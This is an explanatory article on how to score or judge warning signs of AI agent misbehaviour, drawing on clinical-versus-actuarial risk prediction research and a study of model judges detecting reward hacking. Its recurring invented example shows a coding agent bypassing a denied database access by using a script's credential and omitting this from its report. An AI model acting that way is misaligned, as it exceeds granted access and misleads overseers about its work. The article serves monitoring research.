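# Scores or structured judgement: how to flag early warning signs of AI misbehaviour

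## What is a warning sign, and in what ways can several be combined?

AI monitoring means checking what an AI model does after its developer has deployed it, to catch harmful behaviour early. Much of it now concerns agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, running commands and opening files as they go. A *monitor* can be a person reading records, a second AI model, or a small program attached to the model being checked. Minor oddities are much more common than serious incidents, so most of the job is deciding which oddities deserve a closer look.

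A *precursor*, or warning sign, is a minor or ambiguous behaviour that people think makes serious misbehaviour more likely later. Calling something a precursor is a guess about the future, so it can be wrong. The serious misbehaviour is the *escalation*, and passing a case to a reviewer is a *referral*.

Psychologists who assess violent offenders have long faced a similar problem. They see many people with worrying histories and have to judge which of them will hurt somebody. Since the 1950s they have argued over whether a fixed formula or an expert should combine the warning signs, and in the 1990s a compromise appeared, in which the expert works through a set list. By 2010 researchers had built more than 400 risk assessment tools, according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021). All of this research is about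 people, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison on AI monitors, so any lessons for them are by analogy.

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to repair a data job that fails every night. The agent tries to read a production database, but the system denies it access. It then searches the configuration files, finds a deployment script's credential, and uses it to read the database. The repair works. The agent's final report describes the faulty query and the fix but omits the denied access and its use of the script's credential.

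Nothing broke, and the user got a working job. But the agent bypassed a refusal, used a credential nobody had given it for this task, and didn't report doing so. Each of these has a possible innocent explanation. The credential was in a file the agent had permission to read, the refusal may have been a misconfiguration that a human engineer would also have bypassed, and short reports leave things out. But the agent may also treat access controls in general as obstacles, which would be important to know before it encounters a more important control.

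### Collecting signs and combining them

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the argument with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He began by distinguishing the kind of data an assessor has from the way the assessor combines them, which people tend to confuse. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) later repeated that "clinical" and "statistical" refer only to how data are combined, regardless of their source. In clinical combination, a person thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. Statistical, or mechanical, combination runs the data through a fixed procedure such as an equation.

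It is easy to mistake a mechanical method for clinical judgement, or the reverse. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Its 30 variables were rated from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were as impressionistic as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". The method was still mechanical, because a fixed set of weights turned the ratings into a prognosis. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, by contrast, parole interviewers rated each prisoner's risk of future crime on a four- or five-point scale. Dawes and colleagues count these ratings as clinical judgement, even though they look like scores, because the interviewers worked them out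 in their heads.

In the case of the coding agent, collecting warning signs means establishing that the system refused access, that the credential belonged to the deployment script, and that the agent's closing report mentions neither fact. Combining them means deciding what those findings indicate together. A company can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, if it monitors only the closing report, no formula for combining signs will show that the agent borrowed the credential.

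To make the comparison fair, Meehl required the formula and the expert to use the same information. If an engineer reads the full log while the score uses only the closing report, any advantage the engineer shows is mostly due to the log. Meehl also limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a modern restatement of the argument, that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. His comparison therefore covers deciding whether a session should go to a reviewer, but not working out what the agent was doing and why.

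The line between collecting warning signs and combining them blurs. Dawes and colleagues admit that an overall impression could count either as an input to a formula or as a judgement in its own right, and that it is not always clear where coding stops and integration starts. The same problem arises in monitoring. To decide whether the checklist item "the report is misleading" applies, someone has to weigh what the user needed to know against what the agent left out, which already does much of the combining. The item "the report does not mention the refusal" leaves more of the combining for the next stage.

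### Three ways to reach a verdict

Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, break an assessment into four steps: identifying the risk factors, measuring them, combining the measurements, and estimating the risk. They place assessment methods on a continuum according to how far rules govern this process.

*Unstructured judgement* is at one end of the range, with the assessor doing all four steps from experience. An engineer who has seen many agents use whatever credential they could find reads the coding agent's transcript and closes the case. A colleague who spent last month cleaning up after a leaked key reads the same transcript and refers it. Neither is careless, but they had no guidance on which facts should count or how much.

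The *actuarial method*, at the other end, combines the signs by a fixed rule and ties the result to how often the outcome occurred in past cases. In one of the earliest examples, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors thought to bear on success on parole, gave each man a 1 or a 0 on every factor, and added them up. He then looked at what had happened to the men with each total. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. A new prisoner with four favourable factors therefore belongs to a group with a failure rate of 76%. Burgess chose his factors from expert opinion and did not weight them, so the arithmetic is crude, but the method is actuarial because it ties the totals to observed failure rates.

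A company could treat its coding agent in the same way. Suppose it gives one point for carrying on after a refusal, two for using a credential issued for something else, and one for leaving either out of the report. A session with all three scores 4. The company finds 400 earlier sessions with that score, 12 of which were followed by a serious incident in the same deployment within 90 days, so it estimates the chance of an incident at 3%. (These figures are invented.) Whether 3% is enough for a referral depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm an incident would do.

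If the company had the points but no follow-up records, it would have a *mechanical rule* but not an actuarial one. A mechanical rule is any fixed, repeatable procedure for combining signs, and actuarial rules are one kind. Recht's example of a mechanical rule that makes no statistical prediction is eligibility for a tax credit, which depends on hard cut-offs for income and expenses.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to reading a group's rate as an individual's risk. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home does not have an 80% chance of doing so, because the pattern of his own life determines whether he will. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered complaints of this kind by pointing out that if every patient is unique, the doctor's experience is useless as well, because it too consists of earlier patients.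 Hill's argument seems stronger. The objection should also be weaker for AI agents than for people, since a company may run one model under the same instructions thousands of times, though that advantage lasts only until somebody changes the model.

*Structured professional judgement*, or SPJ, lies between the two ends. The evaluator rates a set list of items, as in an actuarial tool, but then judges the risk to be low, moderate or high without using a formula to combine the ratings. Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues (2017) explain in *Risk Assessment for Future Offending* that the items usually come from a review of the research literature, whereas those in an actuarial tool come from a particular data set. The evaluator may weigh the items freely and consider circumstances not on the list, and is supposed to think about supervision and treatment as well as risk.

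Two widely used instruments show the difference. The HCR-20 has 20 items on a person's history, present clinical state and future management, and the evaluator marks each one 0 for absent, 1 for possibly present or 2 for present. The marks are meant to organise the evaluator's thinking, and although they can be totalled, the total doesn't correspond to a probability of violence. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, has 12 items, and the evaluator looks up their total in a table that shows how often people committed violence over seven and ten years.

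An SPJ reviewer might rate the coding agent on a form with eight items. She gives a 2 for going around the refusal, a 1 for the omission, since the whole report was terse, and a 0 for earlier episodes. She then decides on "moderate", partly because the database holds payment details, which the form does not cover. She recommends withdrawing the credential and reading the agent's other sessions from the past month. Another reviewer could consider the same items, see identical ratings and still decide on "low", because each reviewer makes her own overall judgement.

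### Measuring how well a method works

Comparing these methods requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from a single table. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 sessions, and 20 of them are true cases, meaning they contain what the monitor is supposed to find. These numbers are again invented.

| | True cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
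| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of examined cases that are true cases, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are mistaken, which in this table is 49 of 65, or about 75%.

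Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is not much help when true cases are this scarce. The monitor in the table is right 94.7% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the monitor's cut-off, but the *AUC* (or AUROC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 20 true cases and 980 harmless ones, there are 19,600 pairs; if the true case has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUC is 0.9. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 30 points to every score leaves it unchanged, even though a monitor with a fixed cut-off of 50 would then flag far more sessions.

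*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the monitor had attached a probability of 80% to each of its 65 flags. Only a quarter of them were true cases, so it was badly overconfident, however well it ranked them. A common way to put a price on that error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a true case and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. If a share *q* of a group are true cases and the forecaster gives everyone in it the probability *p*, the average penalty is

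*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast for the group is simply its own rate, as Recht shows for this score and others like it. For the 65 flagged sessions, a forecast of 25% would cost about 0.19 per case, and the forecast of 80% costs about 0.49.

### Where AI monitors fall

In AI monitoring, the closest equivalent of an actuarial score is probably an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and returns a number. If a developer trains a probe on past sessions with known outcomes, and sets its threshold by how often sessions above a given number turned out badly, the probe is like Burgess's tally in being a fixed rule based on an observed rate. A developer could also train the probe on made-up examples of deceptive text and set the threshold at 0.5 because that looks natural. The probe would still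 be a mechanical rule, but it would not be based on any record of outcomes.

A *model judge* is a language model instructed to read a record of another model's behaviour and rate it. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how well six judges detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test or grader without doing the intended task. Each judge received the same fixed prompt and up to 5,021 task records, and had to return its reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100 that the record showed reward hacking. The researchers counted any probability above 50 as a flag. At that cut-off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the harmless records and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%.

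Some of that gap comes from weaker ranking, since GPT-5 Nano's AUC was 0.817 against 0.960 for the Gemini model. But Quan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 Nano's suspicion scores were generally high, so many harmless records exceeded the threshold. A rating of 60 from one judge evidently did not mean the same as a 60 from another. Like the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, the judge chooses which facts to count and how heavily, then gives an overall rating. Unless somebody has checked those ratings against outcomes, the method is closer to unstructured judgement than to an actuarial score, even though software produces the ratings.

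One can object to this classification. Grove and Meehl counted as mechanical any computer program with precisely reproducible output, whether or not its predictions were actuarially optimal. A model judge with a fixed prompt and its randomness turned down comes close to that, so it may well be mechanical by their definition. Recht goes further and treats today's AI as the current name for actuarial prediction. That is fair for a classifier fitted to outcomes, but harder to accept for an off-the-shelf language model, which learned mostly from text rather than from records of which agent sessions ended in trouble. Repeatability is an advantage over the two engineers who disagreed about the credential, but a model judge can give the same miscalibrated number every time.

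A developer can move a judge towards the actuarial end by training it on labelled cases. Quan and colleagues also tried this, holding back each of six data sources from training in turn, and average AUC improved on five of them. The developer can also leave the judge unchanged and record how often its ratings of 70 turn out to be right. Meehl similarly recommended studying how often clinicians are right when they say that they feel surer this time. With such a record, the judge's impression becomes one more input to an actuarial rule, as the psychiatrists' impressions were in the electroshock scale.

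In the counterpart of SPJ, a judge or a person rates a set list of factors and then gives an overall verdict without a formula. If a program instead adds up the judge's ratings and refers every session with a total above 5, the method is a mechanical rule with judged inputs. A long prompt full of things to consider falls somewhere between unstructured judgement and SPJ if the judge never has to rate them one by one.

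### Detecting misconduct and predicting it

The forensic tools and the AI monitors have different tasks, whatever method they use. The VRAG is for *prediction* of violence that has not happened yet. Quan and colleagues study *detection*, asking whether a monitor recognises exploits after they have occurred. The coding agent's session can be used for either task.

Detection means establishing whether the agent used a credential it should not have used and then hid the fact. The evidence is all in the record, so a careful reader with enough time could settle the question. Prediction means treating that behaviour as a clue and working out whether it makes something worse more likely, such as the agent later switching off logging or copying data out of the company. Rereading the record can't settle this, so someone has to decide what to follow (this deployment, or every copy of the model), for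 how long, and what will count as an escalation, and then wait to see what happens.

The table of 1,000 sessions therefore has to be filled in twice, once for each meaning of "true case". If a true case is a session with concealed credential use, the monitor's 80% sensitivity measures how well it detects that use. If it is a session followed by an escalation within 90 days, the 20 true cases may be different sessions, and the 80% no longer applies. Follow-up is also difficult because once the company sees the detour and withdraws the credential, it may never learn what the agent would have done with it.

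## Why do simple scoring rules usually beat unaided experts?

The earliest comparison of a formula with experts that Meehl could find was Burgess's 1928 report on parole. For 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. He compared these totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, who had sorted the men into likely to violate parole, unlikely to, and uncertain. According to Recht, the first psychiatrist was right for 85% of the "unlikely" men and 30% of the "likely" ones, and the second for 80% and 51%. Burgess predicted success for men with at least ten favourable factors and failure for the rest. He was right for 86% of the predicted successes and 51% of the predicted failures.

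Burgess's tally matched or beat the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It was only one point ahead on the successes and level on the failures, but the psychiatrists could set hard cases aside as uncertain, whereas Burgess made a prediction for every man.

### The record since 1928

By 1954 Meehl had collected 20 studies of this kind. Viljoen and colleagues report that he found the formula did about as well as the clinician, or better, in all but one. His accuracy thesis was that a formula will predict at least as well as a clinician under the conditions he set for a fair comparison. Later researchers found many ties, which the thesis allows.

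Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 comparisons from studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the mechanical method won by at least five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, was within about five points of the clinicians in 48%, and clearly lost in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research and looked only at statistical formulas. In Recht's summary, 52% of their 48 predictions favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. They called the evidence for the formulas "not overwhelming", and the formulas' advantage was smaller when clinicians knew the base rates.

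A formula, then, is often no more accurate than an expert. Even when the two are equally accurate, a company with thousands of agent sessions to check has good reason to use the formula, because it costs almost nothing to run.

Few of these comparisons concerned violence, and the ones that did were weak. In their 2021 review of reviews, Viljoen and colleagues traced the claim that structured methods predict offending better than unstructured judgement back to 46 primary studies. About two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and the reviewers rated 89% as having a high risk of bias. Only 12 compared a risk assessment tool with unstructured judgement on the same people. In 41% of the studies, the researchers had no recorded judgement of risk and inferred one from a legal decision, for example by assuming that an assessor who recommended release thought the person was safe. That is unfair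 to the assessor, who may have had other reasons. Researchers had also mostly not tested their statistical models on a second sample, so the models got undue credit for fitting chance patterns in the first.

In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, the same group (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then reviewed only studies that compared the two methods directly, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found 31 studies with 169 effect sizes, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did, across different populations and settings and after accounting for risk of bias. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the advantage, not that the advantage is large. In a 2011 court brief the American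 Psychological Association had called it "modest", which seems about right.

In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that the differences between rules and doctors probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill, and that the better method depends on the benefits and harms of the diagnoses each produces. Differing thresholds could easily confuse comparisons in monitoring too. An engineer who refers 200 sessions will probably catch more true cases than a score that refers 50, even if she is worse at combining the signs. A fair test would compare them at the same number of referrals, or compare their AUCs.

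### A formula that imitates the expert

One explanation is that experts are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, showed this using ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had read the 11-score personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how far each looked psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to build it, so the formula contained only what he could extract from the psychologist's behaviour.

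Surprisingly, the typical copy's ratings had a slightly higher correlation with the diagnoses (0.31) than the typical psychologist's (0.28). (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The copies also generally did better than the psychologists when Goldberg built them using some of the patients and tested them on the others.

Goldberg used an equation from earlier research on judgement to explain how this can happen. It gives the judge's accuracy *r* as

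*r* = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the scores, and *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the copy. *G* is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the copy, so it is high if the judge weights the scores sensibly. *C* measures any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. The copy's accuracy is *G R*ₑ.

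For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The copy scores 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Multiplying by *R*ₛ lowers the psychologist's score to about 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.045. These clinicians had some insight that the copy lacked, but they lost more accuracy by departing from their own usual weighting when they were tired, bored or distracted. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), regard this kind of noise as the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result.

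Averaging several people's ratings can also reduce noise. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than the 0.33 of a formula that imitated that average. By analogy, a company could get some of the benefit of a formula by averaging the ratings from several reviewers, or from several runs of a model judge. This wouldn't remove errors that all the reviewers or runs share.

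Copying an expert improves accuracy only slightly, though. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) gathered 35 studies of such copies. The copy was more accurate than the person in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, although the researchers saw no clear evidence that expertise caused the difference. In Goldberg's data, an actuarial formula that simply added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached a correlation of 0.44, well above the typical copy and the best of the 29 psychologists, who reached 0.39.

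### Why equal weights do so well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how good the weights in a *linear model*, a weighted sum of factors, need to be. He called a model "proper" if its weights were fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if they came from anywhere else, including intuition or a random number generator. He and a colleague, Corrigan, generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each task, fixing only the direction of each factor so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour.

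The table gives the correlations with the outcome for four of the five tasks (the fifth used artificial shapes). The last column is for fitted weights, tested on cases not used for fitting.

| Task | Expert or student judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
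| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, which suggests that the judges' weights contributed little beyond having the right sign. Equal weights did better still, and in three rows they beat the fitted ones. Some of these numbers are uncertain. The 0.19 for the admissions committee, for example, comes from only 23 students. But equal weights beat the judge in every row.

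One reason is that different weights often produce similar rankings. Suppose two factors *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and on the same scale. One analyst uses *X* + 2*Y* and another uses 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree about which factor matters more. Their totals still have a correlation of 0.80. If the factors tend to rise and fall together, the totals agree even more closely.

Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says fitting needs 15 or 20 cases per factor before it beats equal weighting on new cases. The results in the table are fairly consistent with this. Fitted weights predicted clearly better than equal weights in the task with 861 patients and 11 scores, and slightly worse in the tasks with 90 students and 10 factors.

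The coding agent's session shows how little can depend on the weights. The company's score counts the borrowed credential double. Suppose an engineer objects that nobody has any evidence for doing so, and proposes one point for each sign. These are the possible sessions:

| Signs in the session | One point each | Credential counts double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Carried on after refusal | 1 | 1 |
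| Used the credential | 1 | 2 |
| Carried on, omitted it | 2 | 2 |
| Carried on, used the credential | 2 | 3 |
| Used the credential, omitted it | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 4 |

The original session ranks first under both schemes. Some sessions tie under one scheme but not the other, and the schemes never rank two sessions in opposite orders. A long debate about how much weight to give the credential might therefore barely change which sessions the company refers.

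Factors measured on different scales can't simply be added together. If a fourth factor is the number of files the agent opened outside its task, a count of 60 will outweigh all the others. Dawes therefore standardises the factors first, subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread. For yes-or-no signs, this gives rare signs more weight. The presence of a sign raises the standardised total by 2 if the sign appears in half of all sessions, but by about 10 if it appears in 1% of them, so "equal" weights count the rare sign about five times as heavily. Burgess instead added one point for each sign, however rare it was. A company has to decide which method it wants, and the rarity of a sign isn't by itself evidence that it predicts anything.

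Equal weighting also depends on somebody choosing relevant factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. Dawes thinks experts are useful for this, because people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at integrating it. His best example is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They coded a set of features in each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no relationship with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them.

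For AI monitors, the most useful part of Dawes's case may be that an improper model can be built without a record of outcomes. A developer with three known escalations can't sensibly fit weights to eight warning signs, but it can add the signs up. The total would be a mechanical rule but not an actuarial one, because it wouldn't be based on outcome data, and its accuracy would depend on the developer's guesses about whether each sign is good or bad. Nobody in Dawes's studies doubted that good grades are a good sign in a student, but it is much less obvious whether a terse report is a bad sign in a coding agent.

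### Is the contest rigged?

Recht thinks the formula's victory follows almost by definition from the rules of Meehl's contest. The argument starts by sorting the cases into groups with identical recorded data. In a group *x* there are *n*ₓ cases out of *N*, a share *q*ₓ of them turn out badly, and the forecaster gives them all the prediction *p*ₓ, because nothing in the data tells them apart. If *S*(*p*, *y*) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, with 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, the average penalty is

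Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) [*q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

The best prediction for each group depends only on its rate *q*ₓ and on the penalty. This holds for any penalty, even one that is a thousand times larger for a missed escalation than for a needless referral. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree to score predictions on average, the choice of metric determines the best procedure, which is statistical.

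Of the 400 earlier sessions with all three signs, 12 were followed by a serious incident. Forecasting 3% for every session gives an average Brier score of 0.0291, where lower is better. An engineer might read the logs and forecast 10% for the half that make her uneasy and 0% for the rest. If her unease is unrelated to the incidents, she scores 0.0320. If all 12 incidents fall in the uneasy half, she scores 0.0290, barely better than the flat 3%. The company could then record her unease as a new factor and forecast 6% for that half and 0% for the other, which would score 0.0282. When Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", he meant that even a real insight like hers is best used by adding it to the table.

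The argument is sound, but it proves less than Recht's "almost by definition" suggests. It shows that some statistical rule is unbeatable in hindsight, when all the rates are known. A real company has to estimate those rates from past cases, and a rule built on bad estimates can do worse than a good engineer. Recht lists several possible causes, including too few factors, too many, missing data, or a population that changes faster than the rule. Some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. An AI developer can change the whole population in an afternoon by releasing a new model. So the studies from Burgess onwards are still needed, because they show that ordinary, imperfect formulas usually do at least as well as ordinary experts.

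Recht's argument shows that the comparison between rules and experts only covers questions with a short list of outcomes, machine-readable data, and enough similar cases for an average to be meaningful. People therefore still need judgement to answer open-ended questions about an agent's purpose, decide which warning signs to list, and notice facts that nobody thought to list, like the broken leg in Meehl's famous example. Recht also objects to averages because the people affected by a decision care about their own case. That objection matters a great deal in parole decisions, but presumably less in choosing which agent logs to read.

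### Could reviewers learn to recognise an escalation coming?

Some experts do have accurate intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues later formed the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

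Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied experts like these nurses. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, so that similar situations tend to develop in similar ways, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, which requires good feedback. Firefighters judging whether a building will collapse meet both conditions, but people forecasting political events decades ahead don't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review by Shanteau that found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance in clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

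Studies of offending suggest that feedback can make a large difference to how well people predict. Viljoen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018) in which untrained people recruited online predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study without that feedback, which working clinicians hardly ever get, the tools predicted clearly better than people.

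Reviewers of AI agents could get quick feedback on some of their work. If a reviewer suspects that an agent used a credential without permission, she can ask the credential's owner and get an answer the same day. After a few hundred such checks, she might well learn to recognise unauthorised use reliably. But that skill may not carry over to predicting escalations. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for instance, can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

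Suppose a reviewer reads 2,000 referred sessions a year and one in 500 comes before an escalation. She will see four such sessions a year, and the escalation may follow up to 90 days later. By then the developer may have replaced the model. If she acts on her suspicion, she may never find out whether she was right. A paediatric nurse sees many more cases and soon learns whether her suspicions were correct.

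The feedback that an AI reviewer does get could mislead her. Kahneman and Klein use the borrowed term "wicked environments" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. They give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. An AI reviewer could make a milder version of the same mistake. If she puts the deployments she distrusts under closer watch, she will find more misbehaviour in them than in unwatched ones, and her distrust will seem justified even if it wasn't.

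Rarity is a problem for formulas too, because a developer can't fit weights to four escalations a year any better than a reviewer can learn from them. It matters less for an equal-weight sum, which needs outcomes only to check that its signs point the right way. Reviewers could also practise on staged sessions, in which the developer has set up agents to misbehave, and find out immediately whether they judged correctly. Klein's firefighters built their skill partly through imagined fires, but they had also been to many real ones. A reviewer who has practised only on staged escalations can't be sure that real ones begin the same way.

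## Does structured judgement match a score, and should it overrule one?

The experts in Meehl's comparison mostly worked without a fixed list of factors. Structured professional judgement (SPJ) gives experts a list but leaves the verdict to them. The list should help if experts do badly because they look at the wrong things, but it may not help much if they go wrong when they combine what they have seen.

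### An assessment, step by step

The HCR-20 is the most researched SPJ tool. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven steps of the tool's third version, released in 2013. The steps are easier to follow with an invented patient, who stopped taking his medication, drank heavily for a month and attacked his brother with a chair. He has spent the two years since in a secure hospital and now wants to go home to his brother's flat.

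The psychologist first gathers information from files and interviews, then marks how far each of the 20 risk factors is present. The form, the *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* by Douglas, Hart and colleagues (2013), fits on one page. Ten of its factors concern the person's history, such as earlier violence, employment and substance use. Five concern recent problems, such as poor insight or violent thoughts, and five concern the future, such as where he will live and how he will cope with stress. Each group has a spare line for anything the list leaves out.

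In the third step she rates how relevant each factor is to this man. The "employment" factor is present because he has a poor work record, but he had a job when he attacked his brother and losing jobs has never made him violent, so she rates its relevance as low. She rates drinking as highly relevant.

In the fourth step, the formulation, she explains how the relevant factors fit together. The manual's instruction to evaluators, quoted in Chevalier (2017), *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores and summary risk*, is to "tell a story about an individual". In her story, he becomes suspicious of people close to him when he is off his medication, and alcohol removes his remaining restraint.

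She then imagines specific ways he might become violent again. In one scenario he moves in with his brother, skips his injections and starts drinking after a quarrel about rent. In another he lives in a hostel and hits a member of staff. The sixth step is to write down precautions for each scenario: supervised medication, alcohol testing, a different address, a phone number for the brother to call. Finally she separately rates the risks of future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence as low, moderate or high, and sets a date for the next assessment.

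An engineer could work through the coding agent's session in the same way. She might decide that the agent treats a refusal as a fault to repair whenever its task has a clear test of success. Unlike a score of 4 out of 4, that explanation suggests both a worse scenario and a precaution. If a logging service blocked a deployment, the agent might switch the logging off. She could guard against this by making the agent stop and ask when the system refuses it something.

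Scoring an actuarial tool takes less imagination. The total on the original VRAG puts the person in one of nine risk categories (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R*). The VRAG's developers chose the items that correlated most strongly with violent reoffending among male offenders at a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. Most actuarial tools rely on facts that can't change, like age at first offence, so the invented patient would get the same total whether he moved to a supervised hostel or to his brother's flat.

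The Static-99R does a similar job for men charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. The evaluator follows a detailed coding manual, adds up the points and looks up what share of men with that total faced a new charge or conviction within five years. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism* (Helmus, 2021) gives rates from 1% for the lowest scores to 53% for the highest. When researchers test the scale on new groups of men, it still ranks them well by risk, but the reoffending rate for a given score, such as 2, varies between groups for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

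### Do the final judgements predict as well?

Most reviews have found little difference between the two kinds of tool. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) reviewed nine tools across 68 studies with 25,980 participants. They found that SPJ and actuarial tools predicted violence about equally well, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a guide for practising psychologists.

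*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with about 24,800 people and again found no sign that the type of tool mattered. The violence tools had a median AUC of 0.72. When the researchers counted both "moderate" and "high" ratings as predictions of violence, the tools caught 92% of the people who became violent but also flagged 64% of those who didn't. The median positive predictive value was 41%. Violence was fairly common in these samples (a median of 32%), and the value would be lower where violence is rarer. Of the people rated low, 91% did not become violent. Both kinds of tool were therefore better at identifying people who would not become violent than people who would.

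Guy's unpublished 2008 review put SPJ slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.68. Palo Alto University takes this as evidence for the evaluators' final ratings. But Chevalier points out that Guy averaged two AUCs for each sample, one for the final rating and one for the sum of the item marks, so the result can't show how well the final ratings predicted on their own.

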